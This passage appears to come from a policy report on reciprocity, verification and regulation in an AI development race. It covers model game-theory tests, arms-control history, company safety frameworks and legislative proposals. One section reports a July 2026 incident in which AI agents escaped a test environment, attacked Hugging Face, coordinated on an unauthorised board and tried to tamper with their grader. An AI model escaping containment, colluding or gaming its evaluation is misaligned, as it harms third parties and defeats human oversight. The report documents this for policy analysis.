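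The small model's choices also changed with the wording. In one set of tests, Pham and colleagues replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters and described the same race through different stories. Rates of unsafe work differed by up to 34 percentage points between stories with identical rules. Pham and colleagues also describe related research where cooperation between models changed with the language of the prompt and the size of the payoffs, sometimes in the direction opposite to the evolutionary prediction.

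*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models on 1,535 invented situations involving AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Each side chooses once without seeing what the other does, so neither can reciprocate. Across 15 models, 61 percent of choices were the ones that would bring the two sides the greatest total benefit.

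The average combines very different results from individual models. In scenarios structured as prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 59 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 9 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. Two simulated states could therefore nearly always hold back or nearly always race, depending on which company's model played them.

The models also did not consistently cooperate more when it was in their own interest. An agent that cares about its own payoff should cooperate more readily in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash did, cooperating 18 percent of the time in prisoner's dilemmas and 85 percent in stag hunts. GPT-5.2 did the reverse, cooperating 59 percent of the time in prisoner's dilemmas and 31 percent in stag hunts. If models differ this much in games with known payoffs, their choices are poor evidence of what governments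 would do in a race whose payoffs are in dispute.

Simulations are more useful for preparing experiments with people, because they can reveal an ambiguous rule or a promising variation before anyone pays volunteers. They also provide direct evidence about the models, which matters if companies or governments ask AI systems for strategic advice or let them negotiate. Cobben and colleagues found that changing the situation could improve the models' choices by up to 31 percent, and that adding a mediator worked best. A mediator might also help human rivals, but experiments with language models cannot establish that.

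## The record of agreements between rivals, with and without inspection

Four attempts at restraint between rivals outside the laboratory involved anything from no inspection to frequent inspection: a ban on biological weapons, the American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, and two schemes in which American companies policed their own industries.

### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Britain's draft had included on-site inspection, but that the United States and the Soviet Union dropped it from the final text.

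The United States announced the end of its biological weapons programme in 1969 and then destroyed its stocks. At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The Soviet programme grew to include 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

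In October 1989, more than 14 years after the ban took effect, the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. According to Chas (2022), the full extent of the programme emerged only in the 1990s. In 1990 and 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed to open its military laboratories. Talks on how to do so had collapsed by 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and nobody outside Russia knew whether the programme had ended.

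The Soviet Union cheated while its rival complied, and for years it had little reason to fear a response. Because the two sides had only secret intelligence to go on, each could also mislead the other about its own compliance. Until mid-1971, an American double agent was telling the Soviets that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former officials that this did not affect the Soviet decision, but it could easily have given an honest rival a reason to cheat.

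Inspection would have helped only if inspectors could have entered the military laboratories, which Russia kept closed even after admitting the work done there. Countries might never have signed a treaty that required such access.

### Missile limits, from satellites to inspectors

The first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, limited missiles and missile defences without any inspectors. Each side relied on satellites, radar and electronic surveillance operated from outside the other's territory (Woolf, 2011, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*). Both promised not to interfere with this surveillance or hide their forces from it. The SALT II treaty of 1979 also restricted changes to missiles, so it banned the encryption of test-flight data where this would impede verification. But the country running the test decided which data this vague rule covered,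 which left room for disputes.

In the 1970s, American officials considered a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. This test allowed some cheating to go unnoticed. How quickly a violation had to be detected depended on how soon it would become dangerous, as with the response window in Gan's model of a pause. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration argued that even militarily insignificant violations did political damage. Its stricter standard, "effective verification", required the United States to detect those too. Woolf finds that the two standards were much the same in practice.

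The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of land-based missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged detailed data, inspected each other's missile sites and kept permanent monitors outside one assembly plant in each country. In 1989, American inspectors measured the radiation from the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 so that they could tell the two apart inside their canisters. They compared later readings with these measurements, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. The 1991 START treaty added short-notice inspections to check the number of warheads on deployed missiles, and it lasted its full 15 years. Its successor, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to Ifft.

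It is hard to tell how much the inspectors improved compliance, because compliance with earlier treaties had been fairly good without them. The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* quotes an American general's testimony that the Soviets had complied with "the large majority" of treaties monitored from outside. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that this left the treaty open to violation, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. But the inspectors had visited sites connected with the old missiles, so they might not have found a new one that Russia developed elsewhere.

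Detection also doesn't guarantee a response. Woolf reports that many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected their government to do nothing about Soviet violations because it lacked either the weapons or the political will. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank critical of arms control, makes a similar complaint about Washington today. The institute calls Russia's 2023 suspension of New START illegal, and another of its papers notes that the United States kept to the treaty's limits after the suspension until the treaty expired in February 2026. In the race models, by contrast, a conditionally safe developer always retaliates.

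Ignoring a violation can be sensible if matching it would bring no benefit. In 2002, the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that the United States no longer sized its forces in response to the Russian threat. The Moscow Treaty of that year had no verification provisions and did not define the warheads it limited. The limit applied on a single day, 31 December 2012. Rumsfeld argued that neither side had any interest in evading it.

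### Two industries that policed themselves

Public exposure is a weak deterrent when the public can't tell which company is to blame. The American chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a decade in which the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Except for people living near a plant, the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's accident hurt them all, and a company that cut its pollution shared the credit with those that had not.

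Members of the industry's trade association had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. They set their own targets and graded their own progress. No outsider had to check the grades, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the scheme using the toxic emissions that factories must report to the US government. The data cover 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of these firms were members of the scheme in 1990, and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

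By this measure, firms with higher emissions were more likely to be members. After 1990, the yearly reduction in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 among members. Members also improved more slowly relative to their branch of the industry, although this difference is no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox control for lasting differences between firms. The data show no sign that the scheme worked, but they don't establish that it made members worse. Members may, for example, have reported their emissions more fully at the start. The study doesn't measure accidents, which the codes were also meant to reduce.

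The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Without non-members for comparison, observers could easily have credited the scheme for the drop. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the industry had since replaced the old codes and added outside verification to a new security programme.

The nuclear industry's scheme had real inspections. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how it worked. INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months, against standards above the legal minimum. It had no legal authority and relied on peer pressure. The government's Nuclear Regulatory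 Commission (NRC) did its own inspections and could fine utilities. NRC inspectors stationed at the plants had to read INPO's reports and check that the utility had disclosed any serious safety problem. King and Lenox add that INPO twice gave its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

INPO kept its reports from the public because its officials believed staff would otherwise be less candid. One drawback of this secrecy was that, about 12 times in two years, the regulator decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The campaign group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO documents with the regulator's own reports on the same plants and concluded that the regulator had failed to address problems INPO had raised, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*.

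Safety did improve. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in the 1980s to none at the average reactor. The article draws on James Ellis, then head of INPO. There were no similar plants outside the scheme for comparison, and INPO and the regulator both inspected every plant, so their effects cannot be separated using these figures.

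Ellis also lists reasons the scheme might be hard to copy. Most utilities serve their own region and compete little, use almost identical technology and have no trade secrets to protect. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so peer inspection could harm them much more.

### When inspection reveals too much

States face a more dangerous version of this problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two states that bargain over a dispute. One could secretly build up its arms, and the other could respond by arming or attacking. A deal saves both of them the cost of an arms race or a war, but the first state must not gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman's condition for this is

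d × [a + q(1 − a)] × S ≥ d × a × G − k.

Here a is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and q is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total the deal saves the two states, and so the largest reward for complying that a cheater can lose. G is how much better off a successful cheater is than one whose rival has punished it, k is the cost of arming for a round, and d is again the weight on the next round. The deal ends if the attempt is detected or succeeds, because success reveals it.

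Suppose S is 4, G is 12, k is 0.2 and d is 0.95. If arming has a 10 percent chance of success per round, the other state must detect at least 16 percent of attempts. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the minimum rises to 43 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. When a state can meet it with spies or satellites, the two states can make a deal without inspectors.

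If a state can't verify its rival's compliance from outside, the rival has to let inspectors in. The inspectors may also learn where the rival's bases are weak or how its other weapons work, which makes an attack or an arms race more attractive to the inspecting state. The security requirement is the most access the rival can allow before the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. A deal with inspectors is possible only if this maximum is at least as high as the minimum access needed to verify compliance.

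In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed only whether states were complying, however great the temptation to cheat and however slow the response. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would only start the arms race the two would have had without a deal. On this account, arms control usually fails because states refuse the monitoring it needs, rather than because adequate monitoring doesn't exist.

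Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three sets of cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because such ships took years to build and spies could easily see them. They could not agree to limit aircraft, which civilian factories could quickly start producing. Inspection had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain refused it at home because it feared revealing how poorly prepared it was.

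Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, most often at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. That office also had the job of hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to visit it. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it had weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

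Cold War talks in 1964 on freezing missile numbers failed, but the similar SALT talks succeeded after satellites had improved. In the INF negotiations of 1980–83, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the second round, American negotiators proposed access to one production plant, with a sensor that would detect banned missiles leaving it without revealing details of permitted ones. Both sides judged the risk of this arrangement acceptable.

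In the INF case, Soviet leaders may also have seen less risk in inspection partly because they wanted a deal. Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds, and the leadership decided that its military had exaggerated the danger of inspections. Vaynman's later work gives more weight to domestic politics. Her 2026 book argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that governments today would feel enough pressure to negotiate, even before they faced the problem of inspection.

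Others think that states seek agreements mainly to gain an advantage. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points to President Eisenhower's proposal that the superpowers let each other photograph their territory from the air, from which the United States would have learned far more than the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state bent on superiority should prefer to gain it through a deal, with fewer resources. Their argument explains why such a state would negotiate, but it doesn't explain why its rival would accept.

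An independent inspector that reported only on compliance could avoid the trade-off, but both states would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret. Iraq's experience gave it reason to doubt that an inspector would keep its secrets.

AI is more like aircraft than battleships because the same chips and models have civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states, which want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian benefits.

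### What a few chosen cases can show

The naval treaties are enough to show that rivals can sometimes limit arms without inspectors, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a signature alone may not restrain a state. It is much harder to estimate how much inspection improves compliance, because these cases are few and differ in many other ways.

Rivals choose what their treaties limit, and they tend to choose things that are easy to check. Smith (2020) writes in *Verification After the New START Treaty* that the negotiators of the INF and START treaties designed the limits around what the United States could verify. An earlier treaty on nuclear tests left out underground explosions partly because the two sides could not agree on the number of inspections. The success of such treaties is therefore weak evidence that inspectors could check an AI company's safety tests. The Moscow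 Treaty needed no inspectors partly because neither side expected to gain by cheating, so it is a poor guide to an AI race, where both might expect to gain.

The record also leaves out cheating that nobody discovered. A historian counting proven violations in 1988 would have missed most of the Soviet biological programme. Suppose states cheat on four out of ten agreements without inspection and two out of ten with it. If inspectors raise the share of cheating that is discovered from a quarter to a half, the historian would find one violation per ten agreements in both groups. Inspection would seem to have made no difference, although it had halved the cheating.

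## What AI companies have pledged and done, and what laws require

AI companies have no treaty with one another, but several have safety policies that take their rivals' conduct into account. Those policies, and what the companies did in the second half of 2026, are the closest thing to real-world evidence of reciprocity in an AI race. This evidence is hard to interpret because a company may slow down in response to a rival, out of alarm about its own system, or because it expects a law, and outsiders usually see only that it slowed down.

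### Policies that depend on rivals

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company will take when a model reaches them. Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put the required precautions in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that version 3.0 replaced this pledge with more flexible responses. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now argues some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. Anthropic warns in the new policy that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest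 protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The written policy changed less than it seemed to. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the new version, points out that earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. The post also blames Anthropic for the widespread impression that it had committed to pausing even if its rivals didn't.

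The other two companies had added their own conditions a year earlier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed and then announce the adjustment. In its framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

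These conditions reflect different strategies. OpenAI's rule resembles the conditionally safe strategy, because it starts with safeguards and relaxes them after a rival's unsafe act. The duty to check first adds some of the leniency that helped volunteers cope with noisy signals. A company that takes a burdensome precaution only once others have matched it starts without that precaution. Two companies with that policy could wait for each other indefinitely, even if both would prefer to be safe together.

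Any such rule also requires a company to know how careful its rivals are, but public information is a weak guide. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on how well their public disclosures showed that they were keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that a company had published no evidence of protecting its weights. It may still have protected them, so a rival with a conditional policy would have been unable to tell how careful it was.

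### A company that slowed down alone

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a closed test environment while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's guide to the legal problems of a slowdown, hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system grading them.

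OpenAI then paused two weeks of training on models meant for release and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Many projects connected with Astra, its next model, also had to wait for stricter security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, attributes these decisions partly to the incident and partly to early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's framework.

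OpenAI paused unilaterally, weeks before the industry's leaders began to call for a common slowdown. This fits the models in which a disaster hurts the developer that causes it, so a developer that thinks the risk is high enough holds back whatever its rivals do. But we can infer little from it about how long a company would hold back alone. OpenAI describes the decision to pause as harmful to its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

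### The call to pace the frontier

At Davos in January, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both favoured a pause, provided every competitor joined. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to taking one step immediately, whatever others did. He gave two reasons for the change. First, AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, which he feared could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Second, he thought that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in July, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he argued that even one or two extra years of alignment research now could greatly reduce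 the risk.

Amodei set out three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

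Holland & Knight describe how the second step might work. If a model could exploit software flaws unaided at a certain rate, it would have to pass specified alignment tests before the company developed it further or released it. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training runs they do, or their use of AI to improve AI.

The order of the steps fits the theory. An evaluator inside one company gives rivals some reason to believe that company's later promises, and Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. The step requires no agreement, so it also avoids the problem of two companies each waiting for the other to act first.

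Sam Altman, the head of rival OpenAI, quickly endorsed pacing too and promised to give evaluators similar access. Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now develops AI, also supported the call, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools for pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

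Altman's promise is the clearest case in this sequence of one company matching another's safety measure, but it was an easy one to match. Letting evaluators in means giving up some secrecy and staff time, whereas slowing down could make a company lose its position in the market. Musk's support came with a larger reservation. He said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If companies did that, outsiders would find it hard to tell a continuing race from pacing.

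### Objections from two sides

Donald Trump dismissed the calls within two days, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the AI task force that Trump set up in October, objected that a US slowdown would not stop the country's adversaries.

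Other critics suspected that the companies wanted regulation for their own benefit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would crush new companies and protect established ones. It also questions the independence of METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Amodei proposed as an example. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

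Nearly every model of reciprocity assumes that developers are self-interested, so self-interest alone is not an objection to it. But self-interest affects what developers would agree to. Companies that count only their own losses could slow down too late to keep the public safe. They might also agree on standards that keep out competitors but do little for safety.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi attacks Amodei's strategy as not demanding enough. Amodei wants Anthropic to start a "race to the top", in which it shows that careful practices are possible and market pressure leads others to copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few have done so, he reports, other companies nearly always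 take more interest in the practice.

This is public exposure in reverse, because a company gains recruits when people learn that it is careful. It can work without a threat of retaliation. But thezvi objects that Anthropic must stay near the front of the race to have this influence, which pushes its rivals to go faster. Recruits may also exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them. The account comes from the head of the company that benefits, and it doesn't show whether a rival would adopt a practice that delayed it by months.

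### What evaluators inside a company can see

By mid-October six METR employees had offices and company computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted content.

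Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started at this level by reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Before these terms became public, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators.

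Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between inspection and secrecy in arms control. Anthropic's approach is to let an inspector see a lot but publish less. This could work if readers trust METR to object when a redaction hides something important. It is less convincing at the lowest level of access, where the company decides whether anyone reads the findings. In November, thezvi judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving evaluators the full employee-like access that had been promised, largely because both have intellectual property to protect.

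These evaluators mainly provide public exposure. They also help peer observation, but only once they publish, and a report that comes out months later may be too late for a rival to respond. They cannot punish anyone, and their reports would become grounds for a sanction only if a regulator or a court adopted them.

Their greatest advantage is that they can see models before release. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model assumes that a model creates no risk until its developer deploys it. The July incident counts against that assumption, because about 95 percent of the escaped agents ran on an internal research model. A rule triggered by a rival's release, such as OpenAI's 2025 rule, would not have covered this danger.

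OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes different safeguards for three stages. The company contains models in closed environments during research, tests and closely monitors them when its staff use them, and protects against misuse once customers have them. Competitors can try the released model themselves, but they depend on what the company or its evaluators disclose to learn about the two earlier stages.

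OpenAI has also begun to publish how its perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text, have changed over time. The company suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to decide when a model has reached an agreed threshold. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI has left open where the thresholds would lie and how a developer would pass. Like other published test results, the scores would let rivals notice a sprint but also show them how close the race is.

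### When slowing down together may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements without examining their effects, including price fixing and "naked" restrictions on output, whose only purpose is to make competitors produce less. For other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

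A pact to slow AI development could fall into the first group, and Holland & Knight think a safety argument would then be unlikely to save it. They expect a court to treat companies more favorably if they jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables. An existing law on cooperative research gives only partial protection. The embedded evaluators pose less of a problem, since a company can admit them without consulting its competitors.

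On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consumers rely on the executives' public statements rather than leaked documents or secret witnesses. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that the decision to go ahead without one proves intent.

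Lehane says the three companies need no waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. The case depends on what the companies agreed to do, since the consumers do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The consumers want an injunction and damages of three times the harm to customers.

The threat of such damages can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game described at the start, two safe developers earn 3 each, and one that cheats on a safe rival earns 2. Suppose developers that slow down together can each expect to lose 1.5 in court, while one that races loses nothing. Mutual safety is then worth only 1.5 to each, so each does better by cheating on a safe rival, though both would still prefer mutual safety to a race in which each earns 1.

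Reciprocity without an agreement is legally safer. Section 1 applies to agreements, so a company that watches its rival and independently decides to match its pace does not break the law for that reason alone. Antitrust law therefore favours the kind of restraint that relies most on rivals watching each other, and discourages meetings where they could settle what counts as safe or clear up a false alarm. The lawsuit makes even restraint without an explicit agreement riskier, because the consumers treat a public proposal and the public replies to it as an agreement.

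An antitrust waiver would remove the obstacle but could also protect an ordinary cartel. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies have raised this concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. A law that imposed the same limits on everyone would avoid the problem, because companies wouldn't have to agree with each other on anything. Amodei himself considers regulation the most effective way to pace development, because it also covers companies that would refuse to cooperate.

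### A voluntary accord with the White House

On 29 September, Trump signed a one-page accord with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called the approach "self-policing". Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, and hire an independent auditor. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports a fourth safeguard, oversight by the company's board.

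On 3 December, the companies agreed to deadlines for their promises. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they will form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company is to aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

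Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, the accord relies on promises with no penalty for breaking them, but it adds an outside auditor, which that programme lacked. Kupor has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance and enforce existing laws. If only the board saw the reports, the audits would serve none of the three purposes of monitoring, because rivals, the public and regulators would not learn of a failure. They might still help a company that wants to be safe find its own failures.

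### What state laws make visible

Three American states have passed binding laws on frontier AI safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, which start in 2028.

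Anyone, including competitors, can read the published frameworks. A rival can learn from them what a company has promised, but not what it has done. Incident reports contain more useful information, but fewer people see them. In California, they go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. They can therefore support a sanction, but rivals and customers learn little from them that would lead rivals to respond or customers to leave.

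The reporting deadlines are short compared with the weeks for which companies use models internally before release, but they apply only to incidents. A company that quietly skips its tests and has no accident has nothing to report, so someone else would have to reveal the omission, such as a whistleblower or an auditor. With yearly audits, a lapse that begins at a random time continues for an average of six months before the next audit starts. Six months is also the lower end of the period after which Amodei feared a group of agents could take over the internet.

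Fines are small, at most $1 million for a first violation in New York and for each violation in California. A company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that New York's law covers, takes in that much about every 18 hours. Even if the state caught every offence, such a fine on its own would deter only violations that gained the company less than $1 million. The publicity of a prosecution could hurt more, but the chemical companies that King and Lenox studied show how uncertain that is when the public can't tell one company's safety from another's.

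California can also fine a company that fails to follow its own published framework, which makes the framework an enforceable pledge similar to those Han and colleagues modelled for short races. A company can reduce its exposure by promising less in the framework, and the more severe the penalty, the more reason it has to leave ambitious promises out. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Thezvi takes this as evidence that a company will give the state one document and keep another "for real", though Anthropic may have had practical reasons for the split.

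### Three federal proposals

In early December, Congress had three major bills on frontier AI before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table shows how the bills differ.

| Bill | Who would examine the models | Main power over developers |
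|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, power to block release, and limits on the growth of capabilities |

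All three would supply proof that can justify a sanction, which is what voluntary measures do worst. The sanction would also be large enough to matter, because under MONITOR a developer that failed its evaluation would lose the model's sales rather than just pay a fine. In the evolutionary models of a short race, being found out deters unsafe work only if it puts the prize at risk, and blocking a release comes much closer to doing that than a $1 million fine does.

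However, MONITOR's approval applies only to release, so a company could keep using an unapproved model to build the next one. The SAFE draft would have evaluators test models before internal use too. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, limit how fast capabilities grow or how much computing power and other resources go into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

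With such limits in force, American companies would no longer have to rely on reciprocity among themselves. Each would need to trust the regulator to watch the others, which is easier than watching them itself, but would still have to worry about developers abroad. The regulator would need evaluators who keep looking after years of finding nothing, and Bova and colleagues' regulatory market shows how easily private inspectors lose the incentive to do so. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent organisations, so they are more exposed to this problem than SAFE, though government inspectors can grow lax too.

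SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. A disaster would then cost the developer more, without anyone having to inspect the developer beforehand. This would push companies' choices closer to the public interest if victims could trace the harm to a particular model and the company still existed and could pay.

None of the three bills would now override stronger state laws. In the summer, the first version of FRONTIER would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Only SAFE has a Republican sponsor. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the party has not settled how to handle AI and that some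 incoming committee leaders are resisting a special panel on it.

The draft would also take effect slowly. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, evaluators would enter the companies in the middle of 2028. The six to 12 months that Amodei gave in September 2026 would have run out by autumn 2027.

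## Studies of what could be verified, and the US-China talks

No regulator has authority over both the United States and China, so a limit on AI that bound both countries would depend on what each could check about the other. Most proposals start with computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that the most advanced AI needs a great deal of it and that this reliance is likely to grow.

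*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies to AI a distinction used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that a country's nuclear declarations are both correct and complete. Inspectors would have to find out whether known data centres are doing what their owners claim, and whether any large ones are undeclared. The table compares the main methods.

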